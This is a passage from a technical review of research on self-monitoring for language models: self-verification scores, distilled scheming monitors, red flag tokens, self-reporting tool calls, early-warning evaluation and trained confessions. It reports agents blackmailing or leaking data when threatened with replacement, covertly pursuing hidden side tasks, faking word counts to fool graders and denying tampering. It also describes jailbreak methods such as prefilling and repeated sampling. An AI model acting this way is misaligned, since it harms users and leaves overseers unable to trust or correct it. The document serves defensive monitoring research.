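The formula comes from a standard result in reinforcement learning. Suppose the model follows each solution with a one-token verdict, using one token for "correct" and another for "incorrect". The true verdict earns a reward $\hat r$ of 1 and every other token earns 0. The model also pays a penalty, weighted by $\beta$, for moving away from the probabilities $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ it had before training. The best trade-off between reward and penalty is

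$$\pi^{*}(z \mid x,y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid x,y)\, e^{\hat r/\beta}}{Z(x,y)}$$

where $Z$ is the normalising term that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$\hat r = \beta \log \frac{\pi^{*}(z \mid x,y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid x,y)} + \beta \log Z(x,y)$$

So anyone who knows $Z$ can work out the reward from the probabilities. If $z$ were a whole solution, $Z$ would be a sum over every text the model could write, which nobody can compute. For a one-token verdict it is simple. Only the true verdict earns anything, so if that token had probability $p$ before training,

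$$Z = (1-p) + p\,e^{1/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, the factor $e^{1/\beta}$ is about 22,000. For the image marker, $p$ is about $e^{-23}$, so the second term is about 0.000002, which makes $Z$ almost exactly 1 and $\log Z$ almost exactly 0. If $z$ is the token for "correct", its reward is the verifier's mark, so $r_v \approx \beta \log(\pi^{*}/\pi_{\text{ref}})$.

Another shortcut is to replace $\log \pi_{\text{ref}}$ with the constant $c$, which avoids running the original model on every solution. The marker's log probability under that model averaged −23.11 across 300 solutions, with a standard deviation of only 0.04, so a constant approximates it closely.

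An ordinary word such as "Yes" would not work at this setting. Before training, the Qwen model gives "Yes" a log probability of about −9.1 after a solution. A score of 1 would require raising that by 10, to +0.9, but a log probability cannot exceed 0.

The derivation shows what the best possible verdicts would look like, but not that a model can produce them. Only experiments can show how well the score works.

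### Results on mathematics

Yang and colleagues trained three models on a large set of mathematics problems, with eight attempts at each problem, and tested them on up to five sets of competition-style problems. They measured self-verification by the harmonic mean of the share of right solutions the model accepts and the share of wrong ones it rejects. They call this an F1 score, though it differs from the usual F1. A coin flip would score 50%, and a model that accepted every solution would score 0.

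| Model | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, LaSeR | F1, ordinary training | F1, LaSeR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OctoThinker-3B | 30.8% | 32.8% | 51.0% | 72.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.8% | 42.7% | 49.2% | 79.6% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B | 45.0% | 45.5% | 38.8% | 77.6% |

After ordinary training, the models judged their own work no better than chance, even though they wrote out an assessment first. With LaSeR, both 7-billion-parameter models scored close to 80% on judging their own work, using only one extra token. The gains in task accuracy are too small to mean much, but accuracy did not fall, whereas Cacioli's Gemma model lost 7.5 points when it learned to state a confidence.

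The external check is a reward model, a separate model trained to score solutions. On solutions from Open-Reasoner-Zero, the built-in score reached 77.6% and a reward model with 72 billion parameters reached 76.8%. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 79.6% and 80.0%. For the smallest model, the built-in score was clearly lower, at 72.5% against 77.9% for the reward model.

A reward model trained on the LaSeR model's own solutions is a stronger competitor than a large one trained on other models' solutions. Yang and colleagues trained one from the same 7-billion-parameter starting point, using 500,000 of the LaSeR model's solutions. It scored 78.9%, against 77.6% for the built-in score, but it has to process every solution again from the beginning. For most uses, avoiding that seems worth losing 1.3 points.

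The score is weaker at choosing between attempts at the same problem. The F1 figures pool different problems, so a model can do well partly by identifying which problems are hard for it. Within a single problem, the built-in score had an average AUROC of 0.72, and the 72-billion-parameter reward model did no better, at 0.69. The built-in score also tended to be higher for shorter solutions, with an average rank correlation of −0.42 between score and length. Wrong solutions tend to be longer, but a model that relies on length will underrate correct solutions that are long.

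### Which mistakes the student copies

A model trained on a verifier's marks learns the verifier's mistakes along with everything else, but some mistakes do more harm than others. Suppose the verifier gives the wrong mark at random on a share $e$ of solutions. If a solution has probability $p$ of being right, squared error trains the score towards

$$(1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = e + (1-2e)\,p$$

With 10% random errors, a solution that is certainly right scores 0.9 and one that is certainly wrong scores 0.1. The errors compress the range of scores but don't change their order.

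A model trained to imitate a verifier also learns the verifier's systematic mistakes. LaSeR's verifier for mathematics checks only the final answer and its format, so a faulty argument that reaches the right number gets a 1, and the model learns to score such arguments highly. Rule-based verifiers also tend to reject right answers written in complicated forms. A model that learns from these rejections will give those answers low scores too, and testing it against the same verifier will not reveal the problem.

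The results were much worse outside mathematics. Yang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on general reasoning questions, with a separate 1.5-billion-parameter model as the verifier. Among answers to the same question, the trained score had an AUROC of 0.61 on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam benchmark, and 0.58 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. They suggest two possible causes, which the experiment cannot separate: the model is weaker at general reasoning than at mathematics, and the verifier makes too many mistakes.

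The software still returns a number between roughly 0 and 1 for tasks with no verifier, such as judging legal advice. Training doesn't connect that number to the quality of the advice, so a developer would need some human-marked cases before relying on it.

### Distilling a monitor

Agent misconduct rarely comes labeled, so developers who want labels usually create the misconduct themselves by telling a model to misbehave and recording the result. Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, did this for scheming, in which an agent covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. They built two sets of 1,000 invented runs, half with scheming and half without.

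For the first set, STRIDE, one model writes a whole run, including the tool responses. A second model rates how realistic the run looks, and the first revises it. For the second set, Gloom, one model plays an agent with a secret goal and another simulates its tools.

Some runs fail to carry out the secret plan, so Storf and colleagues remove them with a filter that is shown the plan. The filter only has to confirm that a run follows the plan, which is much easier than discovering the scheming unaided. A filter that had to detect scheming without the plan, as a monitor does, would discard the cases that monitors miss, leaving the training set without examples of their shared blind spots.

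Another research team used STRIDE, Gloom and three public collections of sabotage runs to distil a monitor. The teacher, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, received a long specification of what counts as scheming, what evidence to cite and how to score severity. For each run it wrote observations, the best innocent and guilty explanations, and a conclusion with a score. If the score contradicted the known label, the teacher tried again with guidance based on that label. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then graded the write-ups, and the team kept the best one for each run if it was good enough.

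The students were open models that saw only the agent's actions and a short prompt. Supervised fine-tuning on up to 8,688 write-ups taught them to produce the same kind of analysis without seeing the specification. An optional second stage used reinforcement learning to reward readable, calibrated scores that ranked bad runs above good ones. Fine-tuning produced most of the improvement. The second stage added a little, and the team stopped it when the gains shrank and the first signs of overfitting appeared.

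The team tested the students on six collections of runs from environments that were not in the training data, including research engineering, office work and computer use. The best student, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, beat three small commercial models given only prompts, at a lower cost per run. It also beat its own teacher, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was possible because the teacher supplied the explanations but the verdicts had to match known labels. Larger commercial models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, did better but cost much more.

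These comparisons measured AUROC only over false positive rates up to 20%. That is stricter than ordinary AUROC, but most of that range is still far too high for deployment. The student is still an external check. It takes less compute than the check it replaces, but much more than LaSeR's single token, because it reads the whole run and writes an analysis.

More data helped, with diminishing returns, and variety also seemed to matter. The largest gains came from adding the datasets that differed most from STRIDE, such as those covering work in a command shell and covert sabotage of code, although some additions did not help.

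These tests changed the environment but mostly kept to the same kind of misconduct, an agent secretly doing something harmful. New kinds of misconduct are harder for a trained monitor to catch. In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model to give only a verdict on other models' work. Training on insecure code cut the share of such code it missed from 59% to zero, with false alarms on only 3% of good cases. But it then missed 86% of specification gaming in code, where a model exploits loopholes in how people set or score a task. Training on the full set of 153,581 examples, which included no specification gaming, still left the model missing 70% of specification gaming, compared with 49% before fine-tuning.

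Training had apparently taught the monitor that misconduct looks like the training examples, so it became less likely to flag anything else. Written explanations might reduce this effect, since they give the student reasons as well as verdicts, but the two studies differ in too many ways to tell. A developer should test any distilled monitor on a kind of misconduct left out of its training and compare its performance with the untrained model's.

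### A separate student or a built-in one

Building the student into the model being watched is cheaper than running a separate one. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the company's first separate classifiers for blocking dangerous requests raised the cost of running its models by 23.7%. A newer two-stage system adds about 1%.

In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues measured how much compute classifiers can save by sharing computation with the main model. They trained classifiers on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which sought information on building biological weapons. One design reuses the main model's computation and retrains only a copy of its last layer. At an illustrative 4% of the main model's compute, it slightly outperformed a separate classifier that used 25%. A simple probe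 using about 0.1% did better than a separate classifier using 2% but worse than one using 9%. The exact percentages depend on details of the model that Anthropic keeps confidential.

Cunningham and colleagues chose not to train the main model to classify because they expected this to affect its other work, make it harder to patch, and complicate training. Retraining a copy of one layer avoids these problems because the original model stays unchanged. LaSeR does train the main model and so takes on these risks. Giving the score more weight in training made the model worse at mathematics.

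A monitor may not need access to a model's internals when the evidence is already in the text. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) compares probes inside a 32-billion-parameter model with separate monitors that read its responses. The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.982 in detecting harmful responses, and a fine-tuned text monitor reached 0.995.

That small gap matters at low false positive rates. With both thresholds set to target 1% false positives, the text monitor caught 92.8% of harmful responses and wrongly flagged 0.2% of safe ones, while the probe caught 89.6% and wrongly flagged 3.9%. If one response in a thousand were harmful, 10,000 responses would produce about 20 false alarms from the text monitor and 390 from the probe.

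LaSeR also suggests that the score depends mainly on what the solution contains. The trained Open-Reasoner-Zero model scored 77.6% on its own solutions and 77.5% on those of an ordinarily trained Qwen2.5-7B. If its score drew on information about how the model had reached an answer, beyond what the solution showed, it should have done worse on another model's work. The evidence is limited, since both models descend from the same base model and one set of solutions may be easier to judge. The observer described earlier benefited more clearly from access, perhaps because its questions concerned things that the transcript did not show.

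Probes have an advantage in timing because they can read activations as the model writes. When Guan and colleagues scored responses that were still being written, a probe that combined recent readings caught 91.3% of harmful ones, with false alarms on 1.7% of safe ones. The fine-tuned text monitor caught 57.5%, with false alarms on 16.3%. Another text monitor, designed to score unfinished responses, caught 94.8%, with false alarms on 5.8%. Even so, *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) lists lower accuracy as one reason developers have not widely adopted probes.

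The main argument for a separate student is independence. An attacker who manipulates the main model may also manipulate a built-in detector, since the two share most of their computation. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge this risk and did not test their classifiers against people trying to defeat them. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) reports a related problem during training, where a model acting as its own verifier tends to inflate its reward with lenient verdicts unless the training includes a safeguard.

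*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) notes that separate text monitors can be moved from one model to another, while a monitor that reads activations is tied to the model version it was trained on. A developer using LaSeR could keep a frozen copy of the trained model and have it score a successor's solutions. That would restore some independence, but the copy would have to read every solution in full, so the developer would again need the compute for an external check.

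## Training a flag that appears while the model works

Developers can train a model to raise a flag while it works, so that they don't have to wait for a score at the end. A final score comes early enough for a mathematics problem, but by then an agent may have already sent an email, or a user may have read a harmful answer as the model wrote it. Researchers have tried this with a special token that marks harmful text, and with a tool call that an agent makes when it misbehaves covertly.

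### A token for harmful text

In *A Generative Approach to LLM Harmfulness Detection with Special Red Flag Tokens*, Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues (2025) trained three small open models to produce a "red flag token" at any point in a harmful answer. Like LaSeR's marker, the flag is a token reserved for this purpose. The company that runs the model checks the token's probability while the model writes the answer, and removes the token from what it sends the user.

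Developers usually make a model safer by training it to refuse, which means replacing a whole harmful answer with a different one. Xhonneux and colleagues argue that such a large change tends to damage the model's other abilities, whereas a flag changes only one token. If refusal fails and someone gets the model to answer a harmful request, the token can still mark the answer so that software holds it back.

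The harmful training data came from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. The researchers collected 32 harmful answers to each request by disabling the model's tendency to refuse, and also included the model's original refusals. They used 5,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, as harmless data.

In each training step, software picks a random position $i$ in a harmful answer and inserts the flag there. The loss, which is the quantity that training reduces, has three terms:

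$$L = 3\,L_{\text{flag}} + D_{\text{after}} + 8\,D_{\text{harmless}}$$

The first term teaches the model to produce the flag:

$$L_{\text{flag}} = -\sum_{j=k}^{i} \log \pi_\theta(f \mid x, y_{<j})$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y_{<j}$ is the answer before position $j$, $f$ is the flag, $\pi_\theta$ is the probability under the model in training, and $k$ is the first position where the flag may appear. The sum is a cross-entropy, which is small when the model gives a high probability to the token it should produce. A position adds 4.6 to the sum if the flag has a probability of 1% there, but 0.1 if the probability is 90%.

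The other two terms are Kullback–Leibler divergences, which measure how far one probability distribution is from another and equal zero when the two are identical. $D_{\text{after}}$ compares the model's probabilities for the text after the flag with the original model's probabilities for the same text without a flag. $D_{\text{harmless}}$ compares the two models on harmless conversations and has the largest weight. LaSeR protects the model's other abilities by keeping its marker's probability tiny. The cross-entropy term here raises the flag's probability with no such limit, so the divergence terms must protect those abilities instead.

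Because of $D_{\text{after}}$, the flag should barely affect the text that follows it, so a false alarm leaves a good answer intact. A harmful answer also continues after the flag, so other software has to act on the flag to stop it.

The researchers drew $i$ from a geometric distribution, which makes early positions more likely. Since the first term covers every position up to $i$, the opening of a harmful answer gets far more training than the rest. Training on all these positions worked better than training on position $i$ alone. However, a model that has to raise the flag before it has written anything can only judge the request, so the flag's probability also rises when the model goes on to refuse. For the Mistral model, the researchers reduced this effect by starting 16 tokens into the answer.

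### Setting the strictness

A provider can make the flag stricter or more lenient without retraining. One way is to add a constant $b$, called a logit bias, to the flag's raw score before the software converts the raw scores of all tokens into probabilities. If the flag had probability $p$, it now has

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{b}}{1 - p + p\,e^{b}}$$

With $b = 5$, a probability of 0.1% becomes about 13%. The other method leaves the probabilities unchanged and raises an alarm whenever $p$ exceeds a threshold. Xhonneux and colleagues chose this method because it is simpler, with thresholds of 0.001 for Llama 3.2 3B and Phi-3.5 and 0.01 for Mistral.

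The biased flag becomes more likely than not exactly when $p$ exceeds $1/(1+e^{b})$, so a bias of 6.9 corresponds to a threshold of 0.001. The threshold has the advantage of giving the same result every time, whereas a model with a biased flag still picks its tokens partly at random.

With either method, the software tests the answer again at every token, so the chance of a false alarm grows with the answer's length. If each harmless token had an independent one in 10,000 chance of setting off the flag, about 9.5% of harmless 1,000-token answers would contain a false alarm. A provider therefore has to set the strictness by measuring how many whole answers, including long ones, contain a false alarm.

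### Tests of the red flag token

The researchers tested the models on 159 harmful requests held out of training, and counted a defence as successful if the model refused or the flag's probability crossed the threshold. The attacks included prefilling, in which the attacker supplies the first words of the model's answer, and sampling, in which the attacker repeats the same request, here up to 16 times, until the model complies. Even a model that refuses 98% of the time, independently on each try, complies at least once in 16 tries about 28% of the time.

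The flag defended all three models almost perfectly against both attacks. It also did very well against an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting the request, but it helped much less against one that uses the target model's weights to search for a request that works. A refusal also counts as a success, so these results measure the combined effect of the flag and the model's existing safety training rather than the flag's recall.

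A comparison with adversarial training, which trains the model to refuse even under attack, helps to isolate the flag's contribution. On Llama, adversarial training mostly failed against prefilling, while the flag worked. Adversarial training also lowered the model's score by 4% on a test of harmless requests, apparently because the model refused too many of them. The models with the flag scored close to the originals on the ability tests.

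The second comparison is about where the flag appears. *Refusal Tokens*, an earlier project, made a model's refusal rate adjustable with special tokens that always came at the start of the answer. When Xhonneux and colleagues fixed their flag at the start too, it did slightly worse against every attack. Letting the flag appear anywhere seems to help, though not by much in most of these tests.

Someone with access to a fine-tuning service can try to train the safety behaviour away. To prepare for this, the researchers stored the flag training for Llama in a LoRA module, a small set of weight changes that a provider can keep separately and add to a model later. After an attacker had fine-tuned the model on about 100 harmful examples, adding the module restored much of the detection, although stricter settings still produced more false alarms. The module did little harm to legitimate fine-tuning.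 Training on school mathematics raised a model's score from 24.1% to 61.0%, and the score was 62.2% with the module added once and 59.4% with it added twice.

The flag also worked late in conversations, although it was trained only on single exchanges. When the researchers put harmful requests at the end of 50 harmless chats, the flag's probability did not fall as the chats got longer. The longest were about 2,000 tokens, which is short compared with the records that agents produce.

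### A tool call for covert actions

An agent can cause harm without writing any harmful text. Booking an expensive flight, for example, is normal unless the agent is secretly favouring one airline. Lee and colleagues therefore trained agents to report their own covert misconduct through a tool named report_scheming. Much of the flag's success comes from how they made the labels.

They began with 45 synthetic environments in which the agent's instructions told it to pursue a hidden side task alongside the user's task. In each run, a labeller with the full specification of both tasks inserted a reporting call next to every tool call that served the side task. As with Storf and colleagues' filter, knowing the specification makes labelling much easier. Each model was trained on roughly 400 contrastive pairs, which matched a run that called for a report with one that didn't, so the model also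 learned when not to report.

The last training step was supervised fine-tuning on these runs. The runs came from the model's own behaviour, so it mainly had to learn the inserted calls. Lee and colleagues wanted a habit strong enough to make it hard for the agent to misbehave without also making the call. They did not try to make the agent more honest or change its goals, and they expected a single concrete action to be easier to instil than a general value.

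Their main measure is the rate of undetected successful attacks:

$$P(\text{attack succeeds}) \times P(\text{no detection} \mid \text{attack succeeds})$$

A defence can lower this number by preventing attacks or by exposing them. For GPT-4.1, the researchers found that the agent carried out about as many successful attacks after training as before, so nearly all of the improvement came from reports. If the same is true of the other two models, dividing the rates gives a rough estimate of the flag's recall:

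| Model | Undetected successful attacks before | After | Implied share reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 56% | 6% | about 89% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 33% | 14% | about 58% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 41% | 9% | about 78% |

The drop was smallest for GPT-4.1 mini, which by this estimate left about two in five successful attacks unreported. A flag that works in one model may not work as well in another.

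The test runs were quite different from the training runs. They included writing code, administering computer systems and doing simulated office work, with up to 70 tools. The typical run had 39 to 51 tool calls, about twice as many as in training. The agents made almost no false reports on harmless runs, which is encouraging, but a low count is weak evidence unless it comes from many runs. Zero false reports in 300 harmless runs would still be compatible with a true rate of 1%, which would be high for a widely used agent.

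The training also had few side effects. Across seven tests of general ability, the agents with the flag stayed closer to the original model than those trained by any other method in the study. Another method, which trained the agent to ignore the hidden task, reduced attacks but also taught it to ignore legitimate instructions that looked like side tasks. The share of harmless instructions it followed fell from 97% to 4%. Training that changes what an agent does can easily spread to similar-looking cases. If a flag spreads too far, it produces false reports, which take time to check but leave the user's work intact.

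### Misconduct that nobody requested

In all of the training runs, the agent was instructed to misbehave. Because it could see the hidden task, it could have learned only to recognise a suspicious instruction and report the actions that followed from it. Developers are more worried about an agent that decides to misbehave without being told to.

To test this, the researchers put agents in charge of a company's email. Each agent had the general goal of serving American interests, but no instruction to do anything wrong, and then discovered that an executive was pushing to replace it. Lee and colleagues report that the flag carried over to agents that responded with blackmail, leaked confidential data or prevented a rescue. The flag worked better with more training data, in tests using 42, 131 and 395 pairs. Training agents to refuse or ignore hidden tasks carried over much less well.

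This is the best evidence that the agents had learned something more general than spotting a planted instruction, but it comes from one family of scenarios. A dramatic choice such as blackmail may be easier for a model to recognise as misconduct than a slight, sustained bias in its work. The three models are also far less capable than the agents that companies use in late 2026. A more capable agent might recognise its own misconduct more reliably, or be better at avoiding the call.

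### Why the flag and the monitor caught different attacks

The monitors missed many of the attacks that the flag caught, and lowering their threshold for raising an alarm would not have solved the problem. Many successful attacks received a suspicion score below the median for honest runs, so a threshold low enough to catch them would also flag more than half of honest runs.

The flag had its clearest advantage over an outside monitor on tasks where the agent's actions look ordinary. Backdoor code can look like ordinary code, and each expensive flight looks like a reasonable booking. The monitor has to infer the agent's purpose from these actions, while the agent's own computation already links the booking to the side task. When a single action reveals the attack, as in downloading malware, the monitor did as well as the flag or better.

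The flag's detection rate also varied a third to a half as much across tasks as the monitors' rates did. This fits the idea that the flag depends less than the monitors do on how suspicious the misconduct looks from outside.

Some of the flag's advantage may come from the agent having read its own instructions. A monitor that sees only the agent's output would have a much easier job if it also saw the sentence that sets the hidden task. Two findings suggest that this doesn't explain the whole advantage. The flag still did better than the monitor when the monitor could read the agent's private reasoning, where the hidden task would often appear. The flag also worked in the email scenarios, which had no hidden task to read.

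Training the monitors on the same runs did not close the gap either. No single signal stayed reliable when the researchers searched for prompts to defeat it. Using the flag and a monitor together worked best.

### When a correct flag comes too late

Lee and colleagues measure whether a successful attack was detected, but not when. An agent that leaks a file and reports itself a minute later gets the same score as one that reports itself before the leak, though the difference matters a great deal to the file's owner.

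*Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) introduces PREWARN, an evaluation for any failure with a known onset, meaning the token at which the failure begins. The developer first sets the monitor's alarm threshold on a separate set of responses, keeping the rate of one kind of error within a chosen limit, and then runs the monitor on new responses without changing the threshold. Software compares the timing of each alarm with the onset. PREWARN thus separates three abilities that a single score can conflate: classifying a finished response, detecting a failure in progress, and warning of a failure before it starts.

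The researchers applied PREWARN to repetition loops, in which a model gets stuck repeating itself until it reaches its length limit. They tested probes, not trained flags, and loops are a nuisance more than a danger. But loops have a fairly clear starting point, which makes timing easier to study. Three open models gave ten answers to each of 3,630 prompts, with a limit of 4,096 tokens. Claude Sonnet 5 marked where each loop began, and people checked its labels in the test data. The results below are for simple probes on the models' own activations, with thresholds set to give false alarms on 5% of healthy responses:

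| Model | AUROC | First alarm before the loop | Same figure for random alarms | Median first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 0.999 | 66% | 25% | 172 tokens before |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.999 | 59% | 34% | 137 tokens before |
| Mistral 7B | 0.992 | 26% | 17% | 108 tokens after |

All three probes have nearly perfect AUROC. On Mistral, however, the alarm usually came after the loop had started, so the probe could shorten a loop but seldom prevent one.

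AUROC is misleading here partly because looping responses are long. A rule that raised an alarm only when a response hit the length limit had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on every model, even though that is too late for a warning. Even random alarms scored about 0.88 to 0.90, because a longer response gives them more chances to go off. An agent's bad runs may also be longer than its good ones, so a developer should compare any flag with a rule based only on length.

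De Negri and colleagues also showed that AUROC barely constrains when a probe's first alarm comes. They altered real probes' scores within each response but left the highest score, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged. The share of first alarms that came before the loop was 1–2% when they kept only the highest score and 95–96% when they shuffled all the scores. AUROC was also a poor guide to which of 27 ways of training a probe would flag the most text just before a loop.

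A more elaborate probe, which also adjusts a copy of the model's lower layers, flagged more than twice as much of the text just before the loop. But it hardly changed how often the first alarm came in time, and it needs a second pass through those layers. For Mistral, the best version warned in time in 39% of cases, and its median first alarm came 44 tokens late. The researchers suggest that Mistral's activations may contain little sign of a loop until it starts. If so, no training method could produce an early warning from them.

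Early warnings also carried over badly to new material. On programming and medical prompts, which the researchers had excluded from training, the share of timely first alarms from the simple probe fell to 20% for Llama and 12% for Mistral, though the probes still caught almost every loop. The false alarm rate fell below 1% on these prompts, so the fixed threshold was stricter than intended, which may explain part of the drop.

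The timing figures also depend on how the onset of looping is defined. The researchers placed it at the first token of the first loop, before a reader could see any repetition. A later onset would make every alarm look earlier. Loops in Apertus and Llama usually began after a healthy response would have ended, so the probes may partly have learned to react to response length.

Nobody has yet tested a trained flag with PREWARN, but both designs would suit it. The red flag token has a probability at every position, which is the kind of score PREWARN requires. For reporting agents, the labeller already marks each action that serves the hidden task, so the first marked action could be used as the onset.

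### Where harmful text begins

Onsets are harder to define for harmful text, because a sentence that is harmless by itself may be dangerous in context. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) argues that this makes labels on single tokens unreliable. Its benchmark splits each response into sentences, and people judge the text up to the end of each sentence to find where the response becomes unsafe.

Harm seldom appears at the start of a response. *Kelp* (2025) used a language model to find the first harmful word in each response and placed it among the first ten tokens in only 1.25% of cases. The red flag training teaches the model to raise the flag from the start of a harmful answer, or from a few words in, so it often trains the model to predict harm it has not yet written.

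Prediction may be what a provider wants. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) defines the target as the average harmfulness of the ways in which a partial answer might continue:

$$V(x, y_{\le t}) = E\left[\text{harm}(x, \text{the answer so far} + \text{a possible continuation})\right]$$

An answer that has just promised dangerous instructions would score high, even if it hasn't given any yet. A developer could estimate these scores for a training set by sampling several continuations of each partial answer and having a judge score them. Training the model to predict the scores could then avoid repeating this sampling during use, just as training it to state its confidence could.

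However, a very early alarm can also be a sign of crude detection. *NExT-Guard* (2026) compared detectors with human marks on 300 responses that contained clearly unsafe passages. Two detectors trained on token labels tended to fire well before the unsafe text, which the paper attributes to keywords triggering them. That may be right, but because every response turned unsafe, the comparison cannot show whether an early alarm was a good prediction or a lucky one. Finding out would require measuring how often the same detector fires on harmless answers with similar openings, such as a history essay about a bombing. PREWARN's approach seems fairer because it limits false alarms first and then gives credit for early warnings.

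### Choosing a flag and a response

The form of the flag depends largely on where the harm lies. A token suits harmful text, because software can check it at every step and adjust the threshold later. But using a token requires control of the system that runs the model, and the token doesn't show what is wrong. A tool call suits agents, whose harm comes through actions. Lee and colleagues trained theirs through public fine-tuning services, so a company can add one to a model it doesn't host. The call is either present or absent, so there is no threshold to adjust, though a developer with access to token probabilities could set one based on how likely the agent was to make the call.

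The developer also has to decide who sees the flag. If users can see it, an attacker can keep changing a request until the flag disappears, which is a good reason to filter it out, as Xhonneux and colleagues do. An attacker who has the weights can delete the token, so the flag protects only models that users reach through a service. In Lee and colleagues' main tests of agents, the hidden tasks came from the agent's standing instructions. Whoever writes those instructions may also control the list of tools and where reports go, so the reports should go to someone else, such as the company that hosts the model.

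The most direct response to a flag is to end the answer. *A2D* (2025) trains diffusion language models, which fill in the words of a text in any order instead of from left to right, to put the end-of-text token wherever harmful words would go. The token serves as both flag and stop, so the provider needs no extra software to act on the flag. But the same token also ends ordinary answers, so the provider can't easily use it to tell how often the model was about to write something harmful.

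Software can also return to an earlier point in the text and generate again from there. *Think Twice, Generate Once* (2025) describes a method that asks the model during generation whether its text so far is harmless or harmful, and returns to the last harmless point if the answer is "harmful". The method needs no training, but each question takes extra computation. A trained flag could trigger the same return without the questions. The provider would have to hold back some of the text until the danger had passed, so that users didn't read text that was later removed, and this would delay every answer slightly.

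An agent's actions are often impossible to undo, so the order of events within each step matters more. In Lee and colleagues' training data, the report sits next to the harmful call. If the software executes calls as soon as they arrive, a file may be deleted before anyone reads the report. If it collects all the calls in a step and checks for a report before executing any of them, it can block the action with almost no overhead. Some harms leave more time, such as a backdoor in a program, which does no damage until someone runs the program. A report at any point before then gives a person time to review the code.

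## Training a report given after the work is done

A report that a model writes after finishing a task can contain far more than a flag raised during the work. It can go through everything the user asked for, identify the parts the model failed to do, and explain how the model made the result look complete. Getting a truthful report is hard because a model that cheats on a task has often learned to do so because training rewarded it, and it could learn to deny cheating in the same way.

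### How OpenAI trains confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early version of such a report. After the model answers a user, software sends it a system message (an instruction from whoever runs the model) asking for a confession about that answer. The model lists every instruction, constraint and goal the answer should have met, including those the user only implied. It then assesses whether the answer met each one and lists any ambiguities or difficult judgement calls.

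In one example, a user asked for a letter from a famous chef who is trying a new sport, with sentences alternating between 12 and 18 words. The model had trouble counting, so it wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, which could persuade a careless grader that the counts were right. In its confession, the model marked the word-count instruction as not met and wrote that the first sentence did not seem to have 12 words.

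OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a confession after its main answer. The main answer is rewarded for correctness, style, safety and so on. A separate reward model, the judge, scores the confession only for honesty, checking whether its list of instructions is complete, its assessment is accurate, and it mentions the model's uncertainties. That score does not affect the reward for the main answer. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares this arrangement to an anonymous tip line where the model can collect a reward for turning itself in and still keep the reward for its main answer.

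The judge needs no answer key, so training requires no separate labelling stage. OpenAI can request confessions in its ordinary training tasks instead of building special tests of honesty, and each request adds one more answer and one reading by the judge. After training, the judge is no longer needed, though someone or something still has to read the confessions.

Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, OpenAI reports an average false negative rate of 4.4%. OpenAI describes a false negative as a case in which the model breaks an instruction and then doesn't confess, so the 4.4% is a share of all cases, including those where the model behaved well. If the model misbehaved in half of all cases, it confessed in about 91% of those, but if it misbehaved in a tenth, it confessed in only 56% of them.

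### Why an admission can earn more than a denial

A model that has learned to fool the judge of its answers might also learn to fool the judge of its confessions. Barak and colleagues at OpenAI argue that, once the model has cheated, an honest confession is the easiest way to earn the confession reward. They do not assume that the confession judge is harder to fool.

Let $a$ be the probability that the judge accepts an honest admission, and $d$ the probability that it accepts a false denial. If an accepted confession earns 1 and a rejected one earns 0, the average rewards are $a$ and $d$, so honesty pays when

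$$a > d$$

Barak and colleagues imagine a programming problem that the model has a 10% chance of solving properly and a 50% chance of passing with code that only tricks the grader. Tricking the grader is therefore the better strategy for the main answer. They assume the judge of the confession is also easy to fool and accepts a false denial half the time, so $d = 0.5$. To confess, the model only has to point to the lines that trick the tests. If the judge accepts this 80% of the time, admitting the trick earns 0.8 on average and denying it earns 0.5. Confessing earns more even with this weak judge because being honest about the code is much easier than writing code that works.

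The same numbers show why an admission must not reduce the reward for the task. If admitting the trick reduced the task reward by $c$, the model would earn $0.8 - c$ for honesty, and it would earn more by denying the trick once $c$ exceeded 0.3. A developer who took back the full task reward of 1 after every admission would therefore train the model to deny using tricks.

### The experiment with a weak judge

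To test the argument, the OpenAI researchers used a weak model to judge both the answers and the confessions. The tasks were like the chef's letter, with a required number of words in each sentence. The judge was bad at counting, and the model being trained learned to exploit this, for example with the invented word counts, so the judge caught fewer and fewer of the answers that broke the requirement. The same judge scored the confessions, yet they became more accurate during training, until the model admitted nearly all of its failures.

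The condition predicts this. The judge has to check every sentence in the letter to catch a wrong count without help, but it only has to check the sentence the model points to when confirming an admission. So $a$ can be high even when the judge is poor.

However, word counts are very easy to verify, which makes this a favourable case for confessions. The experiment also lacks a control, because the researchers did not repeat the training without the confession reward. They expect that the accuracy of confessions would then have stayed about the same throughout training. But it might have risen, since a model that gets better at a trick may also get better at recognising it.

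### When the judge cannot check a denial

Suppose that an agent has altered a measurement so subtly that the judge would notice only one time in a hundred. A false denial then succeeds with probability $d = 0.99$. An honest account of the tampering is complicated, and the judge might misunderstand it and mark it as inaccurate one time in ten, so $a = 0.9$. Denial earns more reward than honesty, so training will encourage it. The model can even admit to a few trivial faults, because a judge that sees no tampering will accept the list as complete.

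A developer could respond with a large penalty $k$ whenever the judge discovers something serious that the confession left out. A denial would then earn $d - k(1-d)$ on average, and honesty would pay when

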